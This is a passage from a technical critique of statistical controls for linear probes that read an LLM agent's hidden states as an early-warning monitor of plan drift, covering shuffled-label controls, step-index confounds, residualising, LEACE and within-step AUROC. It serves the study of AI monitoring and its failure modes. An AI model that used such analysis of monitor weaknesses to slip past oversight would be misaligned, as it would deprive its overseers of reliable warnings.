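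They do not say how many states this test used, so their explanation could be right. Small samples produce large swings. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for brain-scan researchers, cites work by Combrisson and Jerbi in which classifiers reached accuracies of up to 70% on two classes with meaningless labels. The formula is also only approximate here, because it assumes independent states and a single fixed set of scores. States from the same run are not independent, and cross-validation fits a different probe in each fold.

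Cross-validation can also systematically push AUROC below chance. Suppose there are four states, two positive and two negative, and each is held out in turn. A probe that learns nothing useful from the states will predict the share of positive labels in its training data. If the held-out state is positive, one of the three remaining states is positive, so the probe predicts 1/3. If the held-out state is negative, two of the three are positive, so it predicts 2/3. Every positive state gets a lower prediction than every negative one, so the AUROC over the four predictions is 0.

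Stratified folds prevent this failure because every fold has nearly the same share of positive labels. But a similar failure can happen within tasks if the researcher shuffles labels only within each run, so that each run keeps exactly one positive label, and then assigns states to folds without regard to task. When a run's positive state is in the test fold, all the training states from that run are negative, whereas when a negative state is in the test fold, the run's positive state is usually in the training data. A probe that recognises tasks would therefore tend to give the positive states lower scores. We can only guess whether this happened in Mehta and Datta's test, because they do not describe the shuffle in enough detail.

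Repeating the shuffle a thousand times would largely explain the score of 0.297. If the scores averaged 0.5 but often fell as low as 0.3, small-sample variance would explain it. If they averaged about 0.3, the procedure would be biased. If they all stayed close to 0.5, the most likely cause would be an error in the program. The test would take little compute, because the hidden states are already on disk and the large model does not have to run again.

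Whatever is wrong with the shuffled score casts little doubt on the score of 1.000 on the real labels. A probe with no information would not separate those labels perfectly on held-out states, so the hidden states at layer 8 clearly contain something that correlates with the label.

### Why a step counter also passes

The probe could simply be detecting the step, because the step fully determines the label in this test. States from probe offset +1 get one label, and states from +3 and later get the other.

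A counter of the agent's actions since the plan exchange would pass the shuffled-label control with a perfect score, even though it contains no information about the plan or the model. If the counter replaces the hidden state and lower counts get higher scores, the AUROC is exactly 1.000, because every state at +1 has a lower count than every state at +3 or later. Shuffling the labels may put a positive label on the second action of one run and the ninth of another, so the count no longer predicts the labels and the AUROC drops to about 0.5.

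Shuffling leaves each hidden state with its original step but breaks the relation between steps and labels, which the control depends on. A probe that reads only the step therefore fails on shuffled labels in the same way as a probe that reads the plan's influence, and the drop from 1.000 does not show which of the two was being read. The claim in the first version of the study that shuffling keeps the step structure is true only of the hidden states.

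Labels can be shuffled in a way that keeps their relation to the step. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a control of this kind for models trained on short synthetic sequences. The researchers moved whole sequences of labels from one input to another, so each label kept its position. A control probe could still learn which labels are common at each position, but nothing about the particular input. On strings of nested brackets, knowing the position alone gives an accuracy of 24.2%. The control probes averaged between 24.2% and 24.3% over ten permutations, while the real probes reached 100%, so the real probes must have used much more than position.

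Swapping label sequences between runs would not change Mehta and Datta's data, because every run has the same sequence of yes-or-no labels, positive at +1 and negative from +3 onwards. The shuffled probe would therefore be identical to the real one, with the same AUROC of 1.000. This shows that the label contains no information beyond the step.

The Ridge probe has a better target because its plan signal is measured and can differ between two runs at the same step. A control could move whole sequences of signals between tasks, which would leave the probe only the typical decline over a run to learn. If the real probe scored higher than this control, the difference would reflect something else in the hidden states. Mehta and Datta did not run this control, but the revised version serves the same purpose by comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only the step.

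### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers who probed language models for grammar had already encountered a version of this problem. A probe can label words as nouns or verbs with high accuracy, but it may do so just by memorising each word's usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how accurate such memorisation could make a probe.

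Hewitt and Liang built a *control task* by assigning each word in the vocabulary one random label and keeping it fixed. If "dog" gets label 12, every "dog" in the training and test data has label 12, whatever the sentence. The labels mean nothing, but a probe that recognises "dog" can learn its label in training and get it right in the test. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

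The test used ELMo, an early language model, and 45 grammatical labels. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% of the real labels and 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5. The linear probe's much higher selectivity is an argument for using linear probes on agents as well. Still, its 71.2% accuracy on random labels shows that even such a simple model can memorise a lot.

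A control task is quite different from a shuffled-label control, although the two are easy to confuse. A control task gives every occurrence of a word the same random label, so the labels no longer depend on grammar but still depend on the word. A shuffle might give one "dog" label 12 and the next label 31. Nothing the probe memorises in training then helps it on the test data, so even a very powerful probe scores at chance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs to break the relationship between the hidden states and the property of interest. Taken literally, that description would also cover a shuffle.

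Hewitt and Liang also found that selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which is closer to the input. The perfect score at layer 8 of Llama, early in its 80 layers, calls for similar caution because the probe may be using something as simple as the length of the history.

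In agents, the natural counterpart of a word is a step. Mehrafarin and Konstas used a similar control for their probes on written reasoning, which predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will make the model answer correctly when inserted into a run without reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks. A state's position in the chain might help with the prediction, so one of their controls gives every position its own random label. A probe that reads only the position can solve this task, so its score shows how much position could contribute.

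Such a score needs cautious interpretation. Hewitt and Liang argued that only the probe can learn a control task, because the model has no information about the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method, which uses prompts to extract grammatical labels from a model, reached 74.48% on random word labels, although other tests suggested that the method was highly selective. The model's hidden states identify the words, which is most of what the task requires. A high score on random step labels could likewise mean that the step is easy to read from the hidden states, not necessarily that the probe is too powerful. The score is still useful for testing an early-warning probe, because a monitor that only reads the step is worthless however simple it is.

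Replacing accuracy with another measure would not solve the problem. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This captures how easily a probe learns the labels as well as how accurate it becomes. But if the label is just the step, and the step is easy to read from the hidden states, the message will still be short.

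Shuffling whole groups, as Jamalabadi and colleagues advise, leads to the same difficulty. If the groups are steps, the yes-or-no data have 16 of them (probe offset +1 and offsets +3 to +17), and only one is positive. There are 16 ways to choose the positive step, so even if the real choice scored highest, the p-value could not fall below 1/16, or about 0.06. More tasks would not lower this limit, because they would only add states at the same 16 steps.

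## The step-index control: does the probe read more than position in the run?

A probe that reads only the step can pass the shuffled-label control, so we need a separate test of whether the probe reads more than position in the run. Mehta and Datta's main probe predicts the plan signal, which falls in much the same way in most runs. The hidden state also changes with the step, because each action lengthens the history. The probe could therefore estimate the step from the hidden state and return the usual signal for that step.

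The step index is a *confound* because it is related to both the probe's input and its target, so it could produce a good score by itself. Position can also confound other measures taken from agents' hidden states. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) measured how curved and spread out the path of an agent's hidden states becomes over many turns. Failed runs were systematically longer than successful ones because the agents retried and stalled, and a longer path is more curved and spread out whether or not the run fails.

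### Predicting the step from the hidden state

The simplest form of the control trains a second linear model on the same hidden states to predict the step k:

k̂ = v · h + c.

Mehta and Datta predicted the step index from hidden states with an R² of 0.998 at layer 8 and 0.978 at layer 32. If these figures cover the 17 steps of their main data set, the typical error is about 0.2 steps at layer 8 and 0.7 steps at layer 32. So the hidden states that the main probe uses encode the step almost exactly.

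A high R² from the step model shows that the main probe could use the step, but not that it does. The step model's weights, v, may point in a different direction from the main probe's weights, w. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, the step and something unrelated to it. A step model with v = (1, 0) gets an R² of 1, while a main probe with w = (0, 1) on the same states ignores the step. Because the history grows during a run, we would expect to find the step in nearly any agent's hidden states, so a high R² is weak evidence against a probe.

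A low score would not show that the probe reads more than position either. If the state encoded only whether a step was the first of the 17, it would predict k with an R² of just 0.17, but a probe could still use it to separate the first step perfectly from the others.

In the first version of their study, Mehta and Datta offered only arguments that the probe reads more than position in the run. They wrote that the plan signal has a graded structure that the step index alone does not predict. But that structure was a list of the average signals at four steps, and the step index is enough to predict those averages. They also called the probe's R² of 0.875 its "residual fit", although it was the probe's whole score, with nothing subtracted for the step index.

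### Comparing the probe with a step-only baseline

The revised version makes a proper comparison. Its baseline predicts the plan signal from the probe offset k and its square:

ŷ = a + bk + ck².

Mehta and Datta evaluated both models on the same five task-grouped folds. The probe reached an R² of 0.847 and the baseline 0.575. The standard deviations across folds were only 0.018 and 0.025, so the gap of 0.272 is not due to how they divided the tasks. The probe also scored higher than the baseline within five of the six ALFWorld task types. The exception was examining an object under a lamp, which had only five tasks.

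They also report a *partial R²* of 0.566, with a standard deviation of 0.039. A partial R² is the share of the baseline's leftover variance that the hidden state explains. The usual definition is

(R²_both − R²_base) / (1 − R²_base),

where R²_both is the score of a model that uses the step and the hidden state together. Using the probe's own 0.847 for R²_both gives 0.272/0.425, or 0.64, which is noticeably higher than the reported value. Mehta and Datta give no formula. They write only that the probe explains this much "after residualizing that baseline".

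They may have subtracted the baseline's predictions from the plan signal and trained a new probe to predict what was left. That would be slightly harder, because the probe gets only the hidden state and has to reconstruct the baseline's curve in k as well as the signal. If the errors in the two reconstructions were unrelated, they would add, and an error of about 5% of the curve's variance would be enough to lower 0.64 to 0.566. That is plausible at layer 32, where the step itself is not perfectly predictable. On either calculation, the probe accounts for more than half of what the quadratic leaves unexplained.

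### What a quadratic cannot fit

The comparison assumes that a quadratic captures everything about the signal that can be predicted from the step. It may not, because the signal falls steeply at first and then levels off, a shape that a quadratic fits poorly.

Take an invented signal that depends only on the step:

y = 0.02 + 0.2 · 2^−(k−1), for k = 1 to 17.

It starts at 0.22, and its distance from 0.02 halves with every step. All runs are identical, so the hidden state adds no information once we know k. Yet the best quadratic reaches an R² of only 0.78. The table compares the quadratic with a baseline that stores one average per step.

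| Step k | Signal | Best quadratic | One mean per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.220 | 0.154 | 0.220 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.101 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| 11 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.020 |
| 17 | 0.020 | 0.044 | 0.020 |
| **R²** | | **0.78** | **1.00** |

The quadratic starts too low, falls too slowly, drops almost to zero around step 11 and then rises again, although the signal never does.

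A linear probe on hidden states could fit much better than the quadratic while still reading only the step, because it has 8,192 inputs rather than just k and k². Mehta and Datta's four-class probe correctly identified all 80 states at the first offset, so some weighted sum of the hidden state's entries separates that step from the later ones. A probe can add a multiple of this sum to raise its prediction at the first step and leave the others nearly unchanged. A few such sums would let it follow the steep fall closely. In the invented data, it could reach an R² near 1.00, against the quadratic's 0.78, without reading anything about the plan.

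The partial R² could also be close to 1, so it would not reveal the problem. Subtracting the quadratic leaves a signal of 0.22 − 0.154 = 0.066 at step 1 of every run, and a probe that detects the first step can predict this remainder perfectly.

How much of the real gap this could explain depends on how quickly the average signal falls. Each offset has the same number of states, so the quadratic's score is roughly the share of variance that lies between steps multiplied by the share of that variance that a quadratic captures. If the real average signal fell as in the example, the quadratic would capture 0.78 of the variance between steps. Its score of 0.575 would then imply that a baseline with one mean per step would reach about 0.575/0.78, or 0.74, and the probe's 0.847 would still be clearly better. If the distance from the floor shrank to 40% of its previous value at each step instead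 of 50%, a quadratic would capture only 0.69 of that variance. One mean per step would then reach about 0.83, and almost all of the probe's lead would disappear.

Both curves are guesses, and the few per-step averages that Mehta and Datta published do not show which is more accurate. These calculations show only that the gap could arise without plan information. The revised version's conclusion that the hidden state contains predictive information beyond elapsed steps is still plausible, but it depends on the shape of a curve that the baseline does not fit well.

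A baseline with one mean per step would settle the question. The researcher would average the signal at each of the 17 offsets over the 64 training tasks and use the averages to predict the signal in the 16 test tasks. No function of the step alone could predict it better, apart from small errors in estimating the averages. The calculation needs only the plan signals already on disk and would take seconds.

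### Choosing a fair baseline

Other studies have used more flexible baselines. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares its probes with a baseline that uses the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns. The logarithm helps because it changes quickly early in the run and slowly later. On the invented signal above, a baseline using k and log k reaches an R² of 0.97 with no more terms than the quadratic.

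The form of the baseline also mattered in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), where the task was to predict whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem was right. One baseline used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as the number and length of its sentences. A flexible classifier based on decision trees did better with these features than logistic regression did, so using logistic regression alone would have made the hidden states look more useful than they were. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both a 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one, while the stronger baseline scored 0.78 and 0.77 respectively. Both leads were smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand a probe would need to count as using information in the hidden states.

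They also found a task where position alone was enough to match the probes. In some wrong solutions, the model could still reach the right answer up to a certain step and almost never after it. To find that step, they had the model continue from many points in the solution and counted how often it succeeded. The step usually came late, so a rule that predicted a late step based only on the solution's length was hard to beat. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the step did worse than the rule or only matched it in all ten runs. An average of five such probes beat the rule in one of two training set-ups. With the larger model, they tested only a probe trained on success rates, which did worse than the rule in all five runs.

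The baseline can also take the step from the hidden states themselves. Mehrafarin and Konstas did this in their study of written reasoning, where hidden states from early in the chain were more likely to make the model answer correctly. They shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but broke the match between labels and individual states. A probe trained on these labels can learn only which positions tend to succeed. It can learn that relation in any shape the hidden states allow, so the researcher does not have to choose between a quadratic and a logarithm.

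For Llama-3.1-8B, this control averaged an AUROC of 0.552 over the 25 tasks, compared with 0.836 for the real probe. Their other control, which gave each position one random label, scored 0.615. Position therefore explains little of the real probe's performance in these tests. Shuffling the plan signals among the 80 states at each offset would give Mehta and Datta's probe the same kind of control.

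### Subtracting scores and combining inputs

Comparing two separate scores also has a more general weakness, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, set out for language models. The usual comparison is

Perf(h) − Perf(B),

where Perf is a probe's performance and B is the baseline's input, here the step. If the hidden state contained only the part of the plan signal that the step does not predict, a probe on h might score lower than the baseline. The difference would be negative even though h added something useful.

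Hewitt and colleagues propose training one probe on both inputs and another on the baseline input alone:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The brackets mean that the two vectors are joined end to end, and the zeros only keep the length the same. Since the first probe already has B, the comparison measures only what the hidden state adds. For the second layer of ELMo, the simple difference gave 0.16 bits of information about basic word classes beyond what the word itself provides, while this method gave 0.20 bits.

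The usual partial R² also compares the baseline with a model that uses both inputs. For Mehta and Datta, the more pressing risk is that their comparison overstates what the hidden state adds, and conditional probing alone does not remove that risk. If B is only the number k, a linear probe cannot fit a steep curve to it. The probe will use h to fit the curve instead, and the comparison will credit the hidden state with information that the step number already provides. B should therefore contain 17 yes-or-no entries, one for each offset, so that a linear probe can learn a separate mean for every step.

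### Removing the step

The third form of the control removes the part of the data that the step index predicts before training the probe. This is called *residualising*, and it can be applied to the target or to the hidden states.

For the target, the researcher subtracts the average signal at each step:

ỹ = y − ȳₖ.

A positive ỹ then means that the signal is higher than usual for that step. In the invented data, ỹ is zero everywhere, so the probe has nothing left to predict. In real data, a probe that predicts ỹ on held-out tasks must be using differences between runs at the same step, although these could still be differences in the task. If the researcher subtracts a quadratic instead of the step averages, part of the average curve remains and a probe can use it.

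For the hidden states, the simplest method fits a straight line in k to each of the 8,192 numbers and keeps the remainder:

h̃ = h − (p + qk),

where p and q are vectors with one entry per number. After this, no linear model can predict k from the training states better than their average does. It may still be able to predict a curved function of k. Suppose that one number in the hidden state is 0 at step 1, 1 at step 2 and 0 at step 3. It has no upward or downward trend, so removing a straight line leaves it essentially unchanged, and a linear probe can still use it to pick out step 2. A high score after linear removal, such as the AUROC of at least 0.939 that *Goal-Drift Probes* reports for an ALFWorld agent, therefore does not by itself rule out help from the step.

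A stronger method treats every step as a separate class. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess about the class if all classes have the same average vector, and that the converse also holds. Its formula changes the vectors as little as possible while making the averages equal:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − h̄).

Here h̄ is the average state. The matrix W rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the classes, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With 17 steps, the method removes at most 16 of the 8,192 dimensions. A linear probe can no longer detect a straight-line trend in the step, a steep early fall or a bump at step 2. The proof covers only the data used to compute the averages. The averages will differ slightly on new tasks, so the researcher should train a new step predictor on the edited states and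 check that it fails on the test folds.

#### Step information that survives linear removal

A non-linear probe can still detect the step when the hidden state has the same average at every step. If one number in the hidden state is either 1 or −1 at step 1 and either 3 or −3 at step 2, its average can be zero at both steps, but its square is 1 at step 1 and 9 at step 2. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE. This matters little for Mehta and Datta's probe, which is linear, but it would matter for a monitor built on a neural network.

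*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses two checks for traces of a property that remain after its removal. One trains a small neural network to recover the property. The other trains a separate linear probe for it within each class of the main task, because a property can be undetectable across the whole dataset but detectable in part of it. For the plan signal, the researcher could try to predict the step index separately among states with high signals and states with low signals.

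Removing a confound can also add information about it. Suppose a number in the hidden state is always 0 or 1, and the researcher subtracts 0.01k from it at step k. The number becomes −0.03 or 0.97 at step 3, and −0.04 or 0.96 at step 4. Each value now identifies its step exactly, which the original 0 or 1 did not. A linear probe gains little from this pattern, but a decision tree could use it.

*Confound-leakage* found this effect in both simulated and real data. Its test shuffles the inputs to break their relation to the target, then removes the confound. If a model can now predict the target, the removal must have added the information. According to *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, the risk is greatest when the confound and target correlate strongly and there are many inputs. Hidden states from an agent whose plan signal fades meet both conditions.

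#### Real signal lost with the step

The opposite mistake is to remove information about the plan because it varies with the step. Suppose the plan loses its influence at the same rate in every run, and a probe tracks that influence correctly. Residualising removes the whole decline, so the probe's score drops to zero. Because the data cannot separate the plan's influence from the step, this score leaves open which of the two the probe was reading. *Neuroplasticity within and between Functional Brain Networks in Mental Training* raises the same concern about brain scans of people who meditate, where removing the effect of age may also remove part of the effect of experience.

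This loss could hide a real finding from someone studying how models represent plans, but it doesn't matter to an operator who wants an alarm, because a step counter can supply the shared decline without a probe. The probe is worth having only if it adds something to the counter, and residualising the target by the step averages tests whether it does.

### The mixed-effects analysis

The first version of the study called for a more complete test, a mixed-effects analysis that would take account of the step, the task type, the length of the plan and the overlap between observations and the plan. Such an analysis could take the form

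yᵢₖ = mₖ + β₁Tᵢ + β₂Lᵢ + β₃Oᵢₖ + γŷᵢₖ + uᵢ + εᵢₖ.

Here yᵢₖ is the plan signal of task i at step k, and mₖ is the average level at that step. T is the task type, L is the length of the plan and O is the overlap. ŷᵢₖ is the probe's prediction for a task it has not been trained on, and εᵢₖ is the remaining error. If γ is clearly above zero, the probe's prediction provides information about the plan signal that the other variables don't.

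The term uᵢ gives each task its own level, modelled as a random draw from a common distribution. The model is called "mixed effects" because it combines such random terms with fixed ones. It includes uᵢ because the 17 states of one run resemble each other, and treating all 1,360 states as independent would make the estimate of γ look far more certain than is justified with 80 tasks.

The revised version's baseline covers only the step, and does so with a quadratic rather than with a separate mₖ for each step. The other three variables remain uncontrolled:

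- *Task type.* The comparison within each type goes part of the way. But if the baseline used one curve for all types, the probe could still gain an advantage by recognising the type and predicting its usual level.
- *Plan length.* The average signal falls similarly for short and long plans, which suggests a small effect. It doesn't show that the probe ignores plan length, and a fair test would also let the effect of length change from step to step.
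- *Overlap of observations with the plan.* If the plan mentions a knife and the latest observation lists one on the countertop, both replay histories now mention the knife. Leaving out the plan may then change the hidden state less.

Overlap is the most troublesome of the three because it can change at every step, so neither a step baseline nor a fixed level for each task accounts for it. A probe that detected a useful object in the latest observation could predict a low plan signal quite well. It would be reading more than the step, but an operator could get much the same information without the model's hidden states by searching the observation for the words in the plan.

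## The within-step control: comparing states at the same step

The within-step control scores the probe only on pairs of states from the same step, so the step index cannot help to rank them. Unlike a step-only baseline, this control does not require a curve.

### Same-step pairs

The control needs a yes-or-no label, such as whether the plan signal has fallen below some threshold. Let Pₖ be the number of positive states at step k, Nₖ the number of negative ones and Aₖ the AUROC among them. The within-step AUROC is

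A_within = Σ PₖNₖAₖ / Σ PₖNₖ.

PₖNₖ is the number of positive-negative pairs at step k, so A_within is the share of all such same-step pairs that the probe orders correctly, with ties counting as half. A step counter, or any other function of the step alone, gives every state at a step the same score, so all its same-step pairs are ties and its A_within is exactly 0.5.

The ordinary AUROC pools all the states, so it also includes pairs from different steps. If A_cross is the AUROC over those pairs, then

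A_pool = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_cross, with w = Σ PₖNₖ / (Σ Pₖ · Σ Nₖ).

The weight w is the share of pairs that come from the same step. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* uses the same decomposition with tasks in place of steps.

Suppose 100 runs each have a state at step 2 and at step 5. The plan signal has been lost in 10 of the runs at step 2 and in 90 at step 5. Pairing every state that has lost the signal with every state that still has it gives 10,000 pairs. The table shows how well the step number alone orders these pairs if a later step counts as a higher score.

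| State with signal lost | State with signal intact | Pairs | Ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Step 2 | 10 × 90 = 900 | 450 (ties) |
| Step 5 | Step 5 | 90 × 10 = 900 | 450 (ties) |
| Step 5 | Step 2 | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | 8,100 |
| Step 2 | Step 5 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 |

The step number has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and a within-step AUROC of 0.50. Same-step pairs make up only 18% of all pairs, so they have little effect on the pooled score. A probe that ordered 70% of them correctly, and did as well as the step number on the rest, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.936. That is hardly better than the step number's 0.90, although the probe has real information about individual runs. The share of same-step pairs shrinks as the number of steps grows. If all 17 steps in Mehta and Datta's data had the same mix of labels, same-step pairs would make up 1/17 of the total, about 6%.

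### The published figure of 0.588

Mehta and Datta report one within-step score, 0.588 at layer 8, where the pooled AUROC was 1.000. At face value, the probe ordered only 59% of same-step pairs correctly, so its perfect pooled score came almost entirely from step position. This would be the study's most direct evidence on whether a probe detects more than position, but it is hard to interpret.

The 0.588 figure appears in a list of controls in an appendix. Neither version of the study describes the procedure, gives a confidence interval or reports a value for layer 32, the layer the main probe uses. The figure cannot come from the labels behind the score of 1.000. Those labels depend only on the offset, so each step has only one class, there are no same-step pairs to compare, and the formula gives 0/0. The figure must therefore come from some other label or procedure. Mehta and Datta may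 have divided the states at each step into those with higher and lower plan signals, but that is a guess.

Even if the guess is right, we don't know how far 0.588 is from chance. For scores unrelated to the labels, the standard deviation of A_within is

√(Σ PₖNₖ(Pₖ + Nₖ + 1) / 12) / Σ PₖNₖ.

With 40 positive and 40 negative states at a single step, this gives a standard deviation of 0.065, so 0.588 is 1.4 standard deviations above 0.5. With the same split at all 17 steps, the standard deviation is 0.016, and 0.588 is 5.6 standard deviations above 0.5. The 5.6 is too high because the calculation treats states from the same run as independent. If the runs with the highest signals at one step also had the highest signals at every other step, 17 steps would provide little more evidence than one.

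The plan is also hard to detect at layer 8. In the separate collection of five tasks, the plan signal at the second action averaged 0.031 at layer 8 and 0.184 at layer 32. Leaving out the plan exchange hardly changes the state at layer 8, yet the step can be read from that state almost perfectly. A low within-step score at layer 8 is therefore only weak evidence against the main probe.

### The same fault in brain recordings

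Researchers who decode brain activity have also trained classifiers on labels that coincide with time. Li, Johansen and colleagues re-examined one such study in *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. The study used electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) while people viewed photographs of 40 kinds of object. Its classifier identified the kind of object from half a second of EEG with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

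Each of the six participants had seen 40 blocks of 50 photographs, each block showing one kind of object. EEG drifts slowly during a session whatever the person is looking at, so recordings from the same block resemble one another. Every test recording came from a block that also supplied many training recordings. The classifier could therefore do well by matching each test recording to its block and outputting that block's label.

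To test this, Li and colleagues recorded six new people, who saw the same photographs both in blocks and in random order. With blocks, they reproduced the high accuracy as long as they did not filter out the slow drift. With random order, every classifier fell to chance. They then gave all the photographs in each block of the random-order recordings the same label, regardless of what they showed. Without the filter, accuracy became nearly perfect. Filtering out the slow drift first reduced the original program's accuracy on the original data from about 93% to between 29.7% and 32.4%.

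One participant saw the blocks in two different orders. On unfiltered data, classifiers trained on one session and tested on another did better than chance when both sessions used the same order, because the time since the start of the session still indicated the kind of object. When the order differed, their accuracy fell to chance.

*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) disputes the size of the effect. In its recordings, labelling by block inflated accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% for Li and colleagues. It also argues that showing pictures in rapid random order suppresses the brain signals that a classifier needs. Such suppression could explain part of the fall to chance, but not nearly perfect accuracy on arbitrary labels.

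In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues describe the fault as a confound between the kind of stimulus and the time since the experiment began. Labels based on probe offset have a more extreme form of this fault, because they are defined by time.

For agents, requesting the plan at a random point would partly serve the purpose of random order. Mehta and Datta's program always requests the plan before the second action call, so run length and time since the plan increase together. With random timing, some agents at step 10 would have written their plan two steps earlier and others eight, and a probe that read only run length could not tell them apart. Separating the plan's influence from the time since the plan would still require comparing runs at the same number of steps after the plan.

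### Variation at a fixed step, and enough runs

The within-step control works only if the target differs between runs at the same step, so the choice of label matters. With Mehta and Datta's threshold of 0.15, most later steps would probably have few or no states above it, and the result would depend almost entirely on the second action. Setting the threshold at each step's median would give 40 states of each class at all 17 steps.

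The researcher can also avoid using a threshold by checking, for each pair of states at the same step, whether the probe's prediction is higher for the state with the higher plan signal. Eighty states form 3,160 pairs at each step, or 53,720 over 17 steps. This check would not work at a step where all the states had the same signal.

A score can be imprecise even when it is based on many pairs. Suppose the label is whether the next action is off-plan, and 3 of 80 runs are positive at some step. That gives 3 × 77 = 231 pairs, but an uninformative probe's score would still have a standard deviation of 0.17, so it could easily be 0.35 or 0.65 by chance. When events are rare, a precise score requires many more runs, or many steps that each have a few positive cases.

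Runs also end at different times. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), Mehta and Datta had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each and compared the hidden states of the ten runs at the same step. The number of questions with enough states for a comparison was 99 at steps 1 to 3, 94 at step 4 and 65 at step 5. All six questions missing at step 4 were hard ones whose runs had ended early. Later steps may therefore have fewer runs and a different kind of run. One remedy, used in *Disentangling Task Difficulty*, is to follow only the runs that reach a certain length, so that the same runs appear at every earlier step. Mehta and Datta's main ALFWorld data do not have this problem because they include 80 states at each of the 17 steps.

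The researcher should report each Aₖ as well as the average, because the average could hide the fact that a probe worked only in a short part of the run. In the HotpotQA results, questions whose runs had more similar hidden states tended to have runs of more consistent length, but at layer 40 this relation was absent at steps 1 and 2, peaked at step 4 with a correlation of −0.35 between similarity and variation in length, and weakened at step 5.

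### Shuffling labels within each step

The null hypothesis for the within-step control is that the label is unrelated to the hidden state once we know the step. To test it, the researcher shuffles the labels only among states at the same step. In the example with 100 runs, step 2 keeps its 10 positive labels and step 5 keeps its 90. The step counter therefore still has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 after every shuffle, so a probe's pooled AUROC has to beat 0.90 rather than 0.50. The within-step AUROC of an uninformative probe stays around 0.50.

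The researcher can retrain the probe after each shuffle, or keep its original held-out predictions and shuffle only the labels used for scoring. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* uses the second method, but shuffles labels within each task rather than within each step. Keeping the original predictions takes much less compute, but retraining also tests the training procedure and could reveal a leak between training and test data.

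Real signals change gradually, so a run with an unusually high signal at step 5 probably has one at step 6 too. Shuffling separately at each step breaks up these sequences, so the shuffled scores vary too little and an ordinary result looks significant.

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) shows how serious such errors can be. Earlier studies had reported that some neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, track the reward an animal expects from an action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and had no relation to the task. A standard analysis classified 42% of them as tracking expected reward, when only about 10% should have passed by chance. Firing rates and expected rewards both change slowly, so they often rise and fall together by accident. The analysis treats every trial as independent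 evidence, and adding more trials does not fix this.

One of the earlier studies tried to correct for drift by shuffling each neuron's activity within blocks of trials, but still misclassified unrelated neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein instead compared each neuron's activity with the expected rewards from its own session and from other sessions. A neuron passed only if the match with its own session was unusually strong. This reduced false detections in the simulation to the expected 10%. In real recordings from rats, the share of neurons that passed fell from 32% to 3.6%. The stricter test also found fewer of the simulated neurons that did track expected reward, 29% compared with 42% for the standard analysis.

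For agents, the equivalent is to exchange whole sequences of labels between runs, which also preserves gradual changes within a run. This is straightforward when the sequences have equal length, as they do in Mehta and Datta's main data. Researchers should also avoid grouping neighbouring steps to get more pairs. In a group of steps 1 to 3, for example, the step would still vary, and the signal falls fastest over those steps.

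### When the two step controls disagree

The within-step control and the step-only baseline can give conflicting results for the same probe. A probe that reads only the step can beat the baseline if the baseline's quadratic fits poorly, but the within-step control will still correctly give it an AUROC of about 0.5.

A probe can also score below the baseline and still pass the within-step control. Suppose the step accounts for 90% of the variance in the plan signal and differences between runs account for the other 10%. A probe that perfectly captured those differences and nothing else would have an R² of 0.10, compared with 0.90 for the baseline, but a within-step AUROC of 1.00. It would be useful only in combination with a step counter.

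The within-step AUROC can mislead because it depends only on how the probe ranks the signals. If the signals at step 12 all lay between 0.026 and 0.028, a probe that ranked them perfectly would score 1.00, although the differences would be too small to matter to an operator. R² would show almost no gain over predicting each step's average. It is therefore best to report both measures, with one mean per step as the baseline.

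Mehta and Datta's two results seem to disagree in this way. At layer 32 the probe clearly beat the quadratic, while the within-step score at layer 8 was only 0.588. The difference in layers or the quadratic's poor fit may explain this, and a within-step comparison at layer 32 would help show which. If a baseline with one mean per step had an R² of 0.74, 26% of the variance would lie within steps. The probe leaves 15.3% of the total variance unexplained, so it would account for about 41% of the variance within steps. Assuming the probe captures the average decline exactly and the signals at each step follow a bell curve, it would order about 72% of same-step pairs correctly. If the baseline had an R² of 0.83, the probe would account for only 10% of the within-step variance and order about 60% of the pairs correctly.

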